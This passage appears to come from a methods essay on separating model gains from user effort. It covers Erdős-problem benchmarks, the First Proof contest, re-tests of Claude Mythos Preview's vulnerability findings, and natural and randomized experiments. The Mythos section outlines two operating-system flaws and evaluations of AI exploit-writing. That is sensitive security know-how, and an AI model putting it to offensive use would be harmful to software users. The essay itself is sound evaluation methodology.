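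The error also allowed a second comparison. Because the harness charged Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at the same rates, it gave them roughly the same allowance of tokens. Astra solved three problems with equal tokens and two with equal money, while Sol solved none in either case. The choice of unit therefore changed Astra's score by one problem, which is a large share of a total of three.

A model that scored zero may also have found a useful argument but failed to write it in Lean within the budget. In an extreme example from Epoch's announcement, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. Part of Astra's advantage could be skill in formalising proofs. That would still be a model effect, but it would matter less to a mathematician who is happy to read prose.

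### How strong the evidence is

Suppose that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally good. They made 136 attempts between them and had two successes. If each success was equally likely to come from any attempt, the probability that both belong to Astra is

(68/136) × (67/135) ≈ 0.25

This calculation is a one-sided Fisher exact test. A result at least this favourable to Astra would occur by luck about a quarter of the time, so one run of each model is weak evidence that Astra is better than Sol. Similarly, a model with a 3% chance of solving each of the 68 problems would score zero in about 13% of runs.

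Pooling the four other models gives a stronger result. Between them they made 272 attempts with no success, and the probability that Astra would get both successes by chance falls to about 4%. But this calculation treats four different models as one. It is evidence that Astra is better than the group as a whole, but one of them could still be nearly as good.

Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying agent settings. Astra solved five problems at least once, and the repeated attempts are more informative than the benchmark score. To use them fairly, an analyst should leave out one success per problem, because that success is the reason for looking at the problem.

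| Problem | Astra, all attempts | Astra, leaving out one success | Other four models, pooled | Probability of a result this favourable to Astra by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 3/7 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1/126 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1/35 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

Nine attempts remain for Problem 74, and five of them succeeded. There are 126 ways to choose five attempts out of nine, and only one of them gives all five successes to Astra. So if all the models were equally likely to solve the problem, the chance of this result would be one in 126. The same reasoning gives one in 35 for Problem 126, and both figures are far stronger evidence than 0.25.

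The repeats on problems 548 and 571 add nothing to the case for Astra, because apart from the success that drew attention to each problem, Astra has no successes on them, and neither do the other models. Astra's benchmark attempt at Problem 548 cost at least $545 and failed, while another attempt succeeded for $363. If someone later tests Astra as the "older model" and gives it only one try at this problem, it may well fail, and the tester could wrongly conclude that Astra was never able to solve it.

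Pooling the older models' results leaves more doubt than the small probabilities suggest. The four failures on Problem 74 come from four models that each tried once. Astra succeeded five times, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed once. If the two were equally capable, the single failure would be Sol's one time in six. For Problem 126, the chance is one in four. The chance of both is one in 24, or about 4%. This is moderate evidence that Astra is better than its immediate predecessor on these problems, but it doesn't show much about how large the difference is.

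The varied agent settings are another weakness, because only Astra had them. They may not have mattered much, since Epoch had tested the delegation tools and the library of papers on a different set of open conjectures, and neither improved accuracy over a basic loop. The larger budgets probably mattered less, because every solution to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, though a model told it has more to spend may explore for longer.

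Giving GPT-5.6 Sol five more tries at Problem 74 and three more at Problem 126, in the original harness, would settle much of this for at most $2,400. By comparison, Epoch's attempts with Astra cost over $220,000 in total.

Some evidence also suggests that Astra was not reciting a memorised proof. After a first look, Epoch judged that Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of Problem 126 also contained three. A model that had seen one unpublished solution would be more likely to repeat it.

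### Choosing problems by the new model's successes

Many re-tests start from a list of the new model's successes, which biases the comparison in its favor even if everything else is equal. Suppose two identical models each have a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The "new" one tries them all and solves about ten. If a tester then gives only those ten to the "old" one, it will solve about one, so the new model will appear ten times as successful even though the two are the same.

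We would also expect the new model to solve one of the same ten problems on a second run, and comparing the two fresh runs would remove the bias. Real problems differ in difficulty, so both models would probably solve more than one in a fresh run, but the new model's original score of ten out of ten would still be inflated.

Like the AlphaProof Nexus re-tests, fresh runs still miss any problem that only the old model can solve. Epoch's list avoids this gap.

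Testers can also give the older model too much help by accident. Once people know a solution, they tend to restate the problem with that solution in mind. They might ask for a counterexample, or define the exact quantity the proof depends on. A prompt for Problem 74 that began "show that three colours are enough" would reveal the direction of the answer, which Erdős and his colleagues had guessed wrongly. An older model that succeeded with such a prompt would not have shown that it could solve the original problem.

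Leaks are mainly a danger when testing later models, whose training data may include the solutions. An older model's training ended before the solutions appeared, so blocking its internet access is enough. Epoch plans to drop every problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. With 17 of the 68 solved by 29 October, a model trained in November could be compared with Astra on only 51. The comparison would exclude problems 74 and 126, which provide nearly all the evidence for Astra's lead.

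Epoch argues that failures should remain informative even after a leak. If a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, it is presumably weaker at mathematics. That inference is reasonable for Problem 74, which Astra solved every time, but it would be a poor one for Problem 548, where Astra failed two out of three attempts.

A more basic obstacle is that companies retire models. Outsiders can then no longer run them, and may be unable to answer a question about last winter's results. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. For the others, the remedy is to run today's models on a fixed list of open problems and keep a record of the failures. Epoch's four zeros are a record of this kind, and they will still be usable if the companies withdraw all four models. However, the version of Astra tested on the benchmark was a pre-release one, so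 even the winning entry may be hard to repeat exactly.

### First Proof: problems nobody had published

Another way to prevent a model from looking up the answer is to use problems whose solutions exist but have never been published. In February 2026, in the first round of a project called First Proof, a group of mathematicians posted ten such problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, AI systems solved at least six, but in some cases it was hard to tell how much the people guiding them had contributed.

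For the next round the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe ten new problems from the contributors' own research, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams around publicly available models. Each system received the ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no further human input. Thirty specialists then graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. (One system returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault.)

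For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single entrant got six or seven answers basically right. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

In late April, before the official test, the problem authors tried GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the ten problems. About a month later, systems built on public models solved seven between them. The available models had changed little, so much of the improvement probably came from longer runs and better harnesses. Abouzaid and colleagues also conclude that harnesses can improve on their base models, at a substantial financial cost.

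However, the jump from zero to seven is partly a selection effect. The organisers used the April runs to screen out problems that were too easy, and they discarded two candidates whose answers were quickly found in the literature. The remaining problems were therefore chosen because some models failed on them, not because the new model solved them. This makes those models look worse than they are, and they might have done better on a second try. At least one official entrant, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was not included in the screening, so it had not attempted these problems before.

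First Proof cannot show how much newer models have improved on older ones, because its rules excluded the older ones. Entrants had to perform about as well as the best public models of May 2026. They could also use unlimited tokens, so a difference between two entrants could come from the model, the harness or the number of tokens used.

Published work can help a system solve a problem even when the solution itself is unpublished. Three systems solved Problem 2, a question about Möbius bands contributed by Richard Schwartz, by adapting his published proof of a closely related theorem. Several answers contained phrases and even labels from that paper without citing it. Schwartz had written beforehand that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

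The organisers published everything on 10 June, so later models may have been trained on the solutions. Models whose training ended before that date can still be tested without this problem. Anyone willing to pay for expert grading could give them these ten problems in one of the three academic harnesses, whose code is public, and compare each model with its successor.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

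In April 2026 several companies hurriedly re-tested older models on software flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it could find and exploit such flaws. If older models could do the same, the restriction would achieve little. The argument centred on two flaws in widely used operating systems.

The FreeBSD flaw is simple. The code copies a credential received over the network into a space with 96 free bytes, without checking its length. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long, so up to 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and had survived for 27 years. To find it, a reader must notice that the code fails to check the start of a range, that a comparison fails when two numbers are about 2³¹ apart, and that together these mistakes make the system write to a null address and crash.

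In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, cut out the functions containing these flaws and gave them to eight small, mostly open-weight models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised the FreeBSD flaw. One recovered the full argument for the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model.

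Critics replied that Fort had removed the hard part. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared his tests to a "needle with two pieces of straw". The prompts also contained hints. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, the OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider how two particular comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer. Fort had said that his tests did not show that small models could find the flaws unaided.

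Fort then added a control in response to a reader's objection, running six models three times each on both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. At those rates, a reported flaw raises the odds of a real one by only half. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code, which probably looks less suspicious than repaired code, but recognising a real flaw is little evidence of skill if a model reports flaws in nearly all code.

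Semgrep, another security company, published a reply, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), ten days after the announcement. It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw, with a short prompt and eight runs per model. In 80 runs, no model produced a fully correct main finding. The models did better when given only the relevant function, but still rarely earned full marks.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reached nearly the opposite conclusion with two of the same models, including Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Vidoc also named the right file, but its harness had the model divide the file into chunks and sent a separate agent to examine each one.

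| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, short prompt (Semgrep) | Main finding in 0 of 8 runs, secondary finding in 7 | 0 of 8 |
| The relevant function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8, in part | 1 of 8 in full, 7 of 8 in part |
| File divided into chunks by the model (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

If the two ways of presenting the whole file worked equally well, all three OpenBSD successes would fall in Vidoc's runs by chance only once in 165 times. So the harness seems to be why the same model went from missing the flaw to finding it reliably. The companies graded their own runs by different standards, which may explain some of the gap, and Vidoc reports no false-alarm rate for the other chunks. The harness was also not enough for every model, since GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs in Vidoc's harness.

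Fort answered the complaint about isolated code with a scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model and then has the model review its own warnings. *System Over Model* reports results for six models on the whole FreeBSD file, with the repaired version as a control. Three of them had also been in the earlier control test. Their detections fell from nine out of nine to six, but their false alarms fell from four out of nine to one, so their warnings became more informative. Fort reports no such result for the OpenBSD flaw. His second target was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The scanner detected it more reliably than any of the other 14 flaws in a set that AISLE had found earlier, so that success was selected too.

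The scanner then went through about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with no hint about where to look. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-scoring of its hundreds of warnings. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the code as the famous flaw. This is better evidence than the tests on isolated functions, because the scanner had to search for the bugs. It shows that a cheap model can find new bugs in a large project, but not that the model would find the bugs credited to Mythos.

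Anthropic's costs show how much work the search involves. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the paper notes that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. A re-test that names the file skips most of this search. However, Anthropic's harness ranked the files and then directed each run to one of them, so a re-test on a single file does reproduce part of Mythos's task.

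Selection also affects Anthropic's examples. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that outsiders can't tell whether the published examples are typical without knowing the false-alarm rate in Mythos's unfiltered output. Carlini and colleagues report that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but Anthropic had filtered those reports first, so the figure doesn't provide that false-alarm rate.

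None of the re-tests by AISLE, Semgrep or Vidoc included Mythos, because outsiders couldn't freely use it. They show what older models can do in various harnesses, but not how much better Mythos would have done in the same ones. All three companies sell security products, and Anthropic had its own reasons to present Mythos as exceptional.

The clearest comparison of the models comes from Anthropic's internal tests. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic asked it to write working exploits, programs that turn a flaw into an attack. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Since the older model had found the flaws, the selection did not favour the new one. However, Firefox's developers had already patched them, so details could have reached Mythos's training data.

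Anthropic also ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, a list that did not depend on what Mythos could solve. Mythos took complete control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, never took complete control of any. The Forum essay describes similar results from ExploitBench, a test on known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Mythos reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

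The new model was less necessary for the two famous flaws than the announcement implied, because Opus 4.6 could recognise both when run in a good harness pointed at the right file. The evidence that the new model made a large difference is much stronger for writing exploits, which none of the re-tests attempted. Semgrep's *Mythos*, a companion to its re-test, also identifies exploit writing as the model's biggest advance.

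Later comparisons have been harder to interpret. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, a previous-generation Claude model found 69% more flaws than Mythos of one type, in which a program fails to check who may see a record. But Mythos was running in a product set up to look for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored it differently from the other models. When Daniel Stenberg had curl scanned with Mythos, it found one minor vulnerability, while earlier AI tools had found a dozen or more. Those tools ran first and left fewer vulnerabilities to find, which may explain much of the difference.

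## Separating the model from the people who use it

Crossed designs and re-tests leave out the users. The tester picks the problems and sets the budget, so attention never varies. This is a good way to isolate the model effect, but it can't show how much of the winter's surge came from more people trying, or from the same people trying harder. Measuring that requires data in which people's access to a model, or their effort, varies for reasons unrelated to their chances of success.

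Events sometimes create variation in who can use a model. A company may give a new model to some customers before others, or a government order may force the company to withdraw a model. Economists call such events natural experiments.

| Design | What the analyst compares | What has to be true | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The trend before a release with the trend after it | Without the release, the old trend would have continued | Writing style after ChatGPT; code output at one company |
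| Difference-in-differences | The change among people with new access with the change among people without it | Without access, both groups would have changed equally | Adoption of AI coding tools; upgrades of coding models |
| Withdrawal and return | The same users with a model, without it and with it again | Nothing else changed for them on those dates | Italy's ChatGPT ban; the suspension of Claude Fable 5 |
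| Quiet update | Success before and after an unannounced change of model | Users did not notice, and the harness stayed the same | A proposal |
| Placebo release | A real improvement with a publicised release that improved little | Both releases drew similar attention | Fake dates and price cuts; otherwise a proposal |

The published examples measure such things as programmers' output, not solved research problems. For the Erdős problems, all five designs are still proposals.

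### Before and after a release

In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the months before a release, extends it past the release and compares it with what happened. The usual equation is

*solutions in month t* = *a* + *bt* + *cA* + *dS*

where *A* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and *S* is the number of months since the release (0 before it). The old trend is *b*, any immediate jump is *c*, and any change in slope is *d*.

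*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) applied this design to the medical preprint server medRxiv, using a preregistered statistical model with a break at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of preprints with em-dashes, which many people associate with AI-written text, stayed near 4% for three more quarters, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. An analyst who looked only for a jump at the release would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect. The later change in slope is hard to assign to any one model, because people were adopting the tools while companies kept replacing the models inside them.

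A similar delay would ruin the analysis for GPT-5.2, because the next major release came only eight weeks later and the two models' effects would overlap. The design also fails if another event coincides with the release, as the Christmas holidays did. To check for this, the analyst can fit the same equation to a series that the release should not affect, such as solutions found without AI, or fit it around a date when nothing was released.

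In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that the company accepts. The team used records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 to estimate a lasting change in output after each of three Anthropic model releases. On these estimates, Sonnet 4.5 lowered output by 12%, Opus 4.5 lowered it by a further 19%, and Opus 4.6 then raised it by 85%. But when the team tested a single fake release dated August 2025, it appeared to lower output by 21%. They concluded that the estimates for the release dates reflected other changes over time.

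GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so that month did include a major release. A better model is unlikely to have caused a 21% drop, so the conclusion probably stands. But when major releases are this frequent, an analyst may struggle to find a month to use as a control.

### Giving some people the model first

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, selected organisations received it before everyone else. Suppose an analyst had complete records of attempts by those organisations and by others that wanted the model but had to wait. The success rates below are invented.

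| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | 2.0% | 5.0% | +3.0 points |
| Still waiting | 1.5% | 2.5% | +1.0 point |
| Difference | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | **+2.0 points** |

The early group improved by 3 points, but the waiting group improved by 1 without the model, perhaps because everyone's harnesses got better. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 2 points, the *difference-in-differences*. Comparing the groups only after the release would give 2.5 points, because the early group started 0.5 points ahead.

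The key assumption is *parallel trends*, meaning that without Astra, the early group would also have improved by 1 point. The analyst could instead assume that both groups would have improved by the same proportion. The waiting group's rate rose by two-thirds, so the early group's would have risen from 2.0% to 3.3%, leaving 1.7 points for Astra. The analyst can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of assumption does. With 1,000 independent attempts in each of the four cells, the 95% confidence interval around the 2-point estimate runs from about 0 to 4 points.

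Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of early access, which can include more than the effect of the model. If people with early access also spent more hours on each problem, because they were excited or because OpenAI expected feedback, the 2 points would include the effect of those extra hours.

OpenAI selected the organisations, and it may have preferred ones that were already improving quickly. The analyst can check whether the gap between the groups was steady in earlier months. A steady gap makes parallel trends more believable but doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel.

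Organisations that knew Astra was coming might also have saved their most promising problems for it, which would make their rate too low before the release and too high afterwards. Leaving out the last month or two before access and using an earlier month as the baseline would show how much this anticipation matters.

A *spillover* occurs when the early group's access affects the waiting group. If early users publish prompts that also help with older models, the waiting group improves and the analyst underestimates Astra's effect. If early users solve the easiest problems first, the waiting group's rate falls and the analyst overestimates it. Giving the groups separate but similar lists of problems would prevent the second kind, though not the first.

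### What the company study can attribute

He and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, but to study what happened when developers started using AI tools at all. Developers started in different months, so the researchers compared each one's change in output with the change among that developer's colleagues in the same months. Output was flat before a developer first used AI, rose by about 12% at that point, and kept growing with use. The main estimate was that, at April 2026 usage levels, output was 1.46 times its earlier level. Average output across active developers had risen more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

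Comparing groups that start using a model at different times can mislead when the model's effect grows over time. Suppose one group's scores are 1 point higher than they would have been without the model in the first month, 2 points higher in the second and 3 points higher in the third. Another group starts in the third month and immediately gains 1 point. Both groups improve by 1 point between the second and third months, so an analyst who uses the first group as the comparison will wrongly conclude that access did nothing for the second.

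Some newer methods avoid this error by comparing each person who starts using AI only with people who have not started yet. When the team summarised the effect of adoption as a single step, the simplest method gave 42%, and a version that allowed for each calendar month gave 22%. Two of the newer methods gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the company-wide rise of early 2026 to calendar time instead of to AI.

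The comparison group also included some developers who had used AI. Of the 113 developers whose logs showed no use of the tools, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company had labelled as made with AI. Moving these 36 to the other group and correcting some start dates raised the simplest estimate from 42% to 51%.

The study is good evidence that adopting AI tools raised the number of pull requests at this company, but it can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of other changes. The logs did not record which model a developer used, the company switched harnesses from Cursor to Claude Code, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pressure from the target cancels out only if it affected everyone equally.

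The team knew when each developer started because it had the tools' logs. Dating a user's adoption of GPT-5.2 from the first Erdős solution that credited it would be less reliable. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier study, which dated scientists' adoption of AI from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. People who submit more papers in a month are more likely to have one flagged, so the measured adoption date tends to fall in a productive month, after months with fewer papers. The comment reproduced the apparent rise in output with random flags, with neutral keywords and with data from before ChatGPT existed.

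*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) comes closer to testing model versions, and its title states its conclusion. It compares the weekly output of 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five upgrades with that of 944 who kept using another Claude model. To be included, switchers had to open a pull request with the old model in the week before the upgrade and another with the new model in the week after. This rule excludes anyone who finished nothing in one or both weeks, and a week is a short time to learn to use a new model.

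### Taking a model away

Keen or busy users adopt a new model first, which makes its effect hard to separate from theirs. A sudden withdrawal avoids this problem because users rarely choose when they lose a model. If the model matters, success should fall when it is withdrawn and recover when it returns.

Italy's block on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 gave researchers an early example of users suddenly losing access to a model. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, were less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users did better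 without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) also studied the ban and argues that sudden loss allows more precise estimates than gradual adoption. All three studies compare having ChatGPT with not having it, so they don't measure differences between versions. Some Italians could also get around the block with software that hid their location, which would make the measured effect too small.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a better test of a particular model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Willison (2026) had a script calling the model about once a minute, and its first failure came at 6:59 pm Pacific time on 12 June. Anthropic explained that a US export-control order required it to restrict access by foreign nationals. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls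 on 30 June and access resumed on 1 July, after about 18 days. (McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19.)

The order took effect immediately, so users had little time to prepare. The error message in Willison's log included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and many users could presumably switch without changing their harness. A drop in success would therefore be closer to a model effect than any change measured after the Italian ban.

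Fable 5's return is less useful because the model came back with new safeguards, and subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it. They were due to start paying with credits after 7 July, but Anthropic extended their access to 12 July because of complaints, according to Android Authority (2026). An analyst who compared late June with mid-July would be measuring those changes too. Three days was also a short time to learn what the model could do, and the suspension gave it publicity.

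*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* applies the design to 297 developers who named Fable 5 in a pull request during its first three days. The comparison group is 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July and never named Fable 5. The Fable 5 group is probably unusually keen. The comparison group has a subtler flaw, because its membership depends on what developers did after the model returned. Developers who became busier in July were more likely to try Fable 5, which would remove them from the comparison group and leave it with less busy developers. Data from before 9 June can show whether the two groups were moving in parallel, but not this later sorting.

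The Erdős problems would give too little data for such a test. At January's pace of about 16 AI-credited solutions a month, we would expect about ten in 18 days. Even if a third of them had depended on Fable 5, its absence would have reduced the count by only about three, and a count of ten often varies that much by chance.

### Quiet updates and loud releases

Companies sometimes change the model behind a product name without announcing it. An unannounced update would barely affect how much attention the product gets, so a rise in users' success rate would be good evidence of a better model. But the company might have changed the harness at the same time, and outsiders may not know that anything changed. Someone could use a script like Willison's to send the product the same problems every day with fixed settings, and a lasting change in the answers would show when the update happened. Laboratories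 could do this much better from their own logs, which record both updates and usage.

A heavily publicised release that barely improves the model would help isolate the effect of attention, because attention would rise while ability stayed about the same. Suppose reported solutions rose from five to nine a month after such a release, and from five to twelve after one that brought a real improvement. Attention might then explain up to four of the seven extra solutions in the second case. This assumes that both releases attracted similar crowds for similar periods, which the analyst could check from the number of users, since disappointed users may leave sooner. A model that scores poorly in general may still be better at mathematics, so the analyst should use independent mathematics tests to choose releases with little improvement, before looking at the solutions.

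Price cuts let users buy more attempts with the same model. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) compares OpenAI's price cuts with its model releases and finds that reviews changed mainly around the releases. This suggests that cheaper access was not the main cause in that setting. But releases usually get more publicity than price cuts, so the changes could have come from better models, more attention, or both.

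Some reactions to a release come too quickly for people to have learned much about the model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 releases and found that stocks of companies with more exposure to AI outperformed others within narrow windows around them. Investors were responding to news and expectations, and some of the people who try a new model on an Erdős problem will be doing the same.

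### Measuring attention

All these designs would be easier to interpret with a direct measure of attention. Traffic to Bloom's site is easy to count, but most visitors may only be reading. Forum posts come from more active people, but one success can prompt dozens of comments and no new attempts. The number of distinct users who try a problem is a better measure, as long as it includes those who fail. Hours spent per problem come closest to measuring effort but are the hardest to record, because a user can leave an agent running and do something else.

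A user may write many prompts because the work is going well or because it is going badly, so even an accurate count of hours or tokens doesn't necessarily show how good the effort was.

Analysts who measure attention may want to adjust for it by comparing only months with equal traffic. If the release drew the extra traffic, this adjustment removes part of the release's total effect and can also introduce a new error.

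Suppose Bloom's forum gets busy only when a model is released or a useful new proof technique is published. In an ordinary month, 2% of attempts succeed. A release adds 1 percentage point and a new technique adds 2, and one release month in five also has a new technique. An analyst compares only busy months. Those without a release must all have had a new technique, so their success rate is 4%. Those with a release average 2 + 1 + (0.2 × 2) = 3.4%. The release appears to lower the success rate by 0.6 points, although it raises it by 1.

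The error arises because traffic depends on both the release and the technique. Adjusting for the technique as well would fix it, but in practice there will be several causes like the technique, and nobody will have recorded all of them. Adjusting for attention measured before the release is usually safer, because the release can't have affected that attention unless people anticipated the release.

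### Assigning models at random

A researcher can avoid much of this by deciding who gets which model. In the most useful version, mathematicians receive either the old or the new model at random, behind the same interface and without a label. The researcher separately assigns them to ordinary or extra effort, such as one hour per problem or ten. This creates four groups:

| | Ordinary effort | Extra effort |
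|---|---|---|
| Old model | Starting point | Effect of effort alone |
| New model | Effect of the model alone | Both effects, and any interaction |

Random assignment means that the groups differ in skill and enthusiasm only by chance. Hiding which model people have stops them from trying harder merely because it is new. They may still recognise it from its style or speed, so the researcher should ask them at the end to guess which one they had. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding failed. People who make an extra effort will know it, but the experts who grade their answers don't need to.

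Nobody appears to have run this trial on open mathematics problems, but several trials have randomly assigned models to people doing easier work. Of these, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) came closest to separating the model from its users. In December 2023, the team asked people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Participants got either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without being told which. A third group got DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of their prompts. The analysis covered 1,893 participants. The team later submitted the prompts from the first two groups to both models and measured how closely the images matched the target.

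| Improvement in similarity over old prompts on the old model | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for the old model | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for the new model | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced about half of the total improvement. The other half appeared only when people wrote prompts for the new model, and those prompts were 24% longer on average. The new prompts gave no significant benefit on the old model, so adapting the prompts helped much more with the better model. Both models are old image generators, and users adapted within a single session of up to 25 minutes. The same design would suit mathematics, since a researcher could run prompts written for GPT-5.2 on GPT-5 and prompts written for GPT-5 on GPT-5.2.

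Automatic rewriting, a change to the harness, removed 58% of the new model's advantage. The rewriter often added details that the user didn't want.

People using a better model do not always produce better work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gave more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers each one of 13 models or no model. Each additional year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. On analytical and writing tasks, the strongest models alone scored between about 5 and 6 out of 7. People using those models scored about 4.35, no better than people using weaker ones, and seem to have made some good answers worse. Participants had only a text chatbot and tasks that took under an hour, so the result may not hold for a mathematician with an agent and a proof checker.

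Other trials show that the answer depends on the work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier study of 300 translators, found that models trained with ten times as much computing power raised both speed and quality. In *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024), a support bot for Microsoft's developers passed on fewer unsolved requests when it used a language model, but GPT-4 was not significantly better than GPT-3.5. Comparing the bot only with and without a language model would not have shown this.

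### How many problems a trial needs

Rare successes make a trial of open problems expensive. Suppose that the old model solves 2% of problems and the new one 5%, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of problems needed for each model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

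The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The trial needs about 1,170 problems in all, but Bloom's site lists only 652 open ones and Epoch AI's set has 68.

This also assumes that the attempts are independent. If each mathematician tries ten problems, a skilled one may solve several and an unskilled one none. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the researcher needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many attempts, or about 1,110 for each model.

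Testing both models on the same problems considerably reduces the number of attempts needed. Most problems will be too hard for both models, and a few will be easy enough for both to solve. Only the problems that exactly one model solves count towards the comparison. Suppose that both models solve 1.5% of the problems, the new one alone solves 3.5% and the old one alone 0.5%. The overall rates are still 5% and 2%, but about 350 problems are now enough, which means roughly 700 attempts instead of 1,170. The researcher would expect the new model alone to solve about 12 of those problems and the old one alone to solve about two.

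The same person can't try a problem with both models, because the first attempt would help with the second. So each problem needs two people, randomly assigned one model each. This brings back some of the variation between people, so 350 is an optimistic figure.

An experiment can test extra effort alongside the new model with few additional attempts if the researcher only wants the average effect of each change, because every attempt provides information about both. Finding out whether extra effort helps more with the new model is much harder, because detecting an interaction of 3 points takes roughly four times as many attempts as detecting a model effect of 3 points.

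### A trial with fewer successes than expected

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows that guesses about success rates can be badly wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

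The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it on the main sequence of three tasks. Only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded without AI, and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with it. At such low rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

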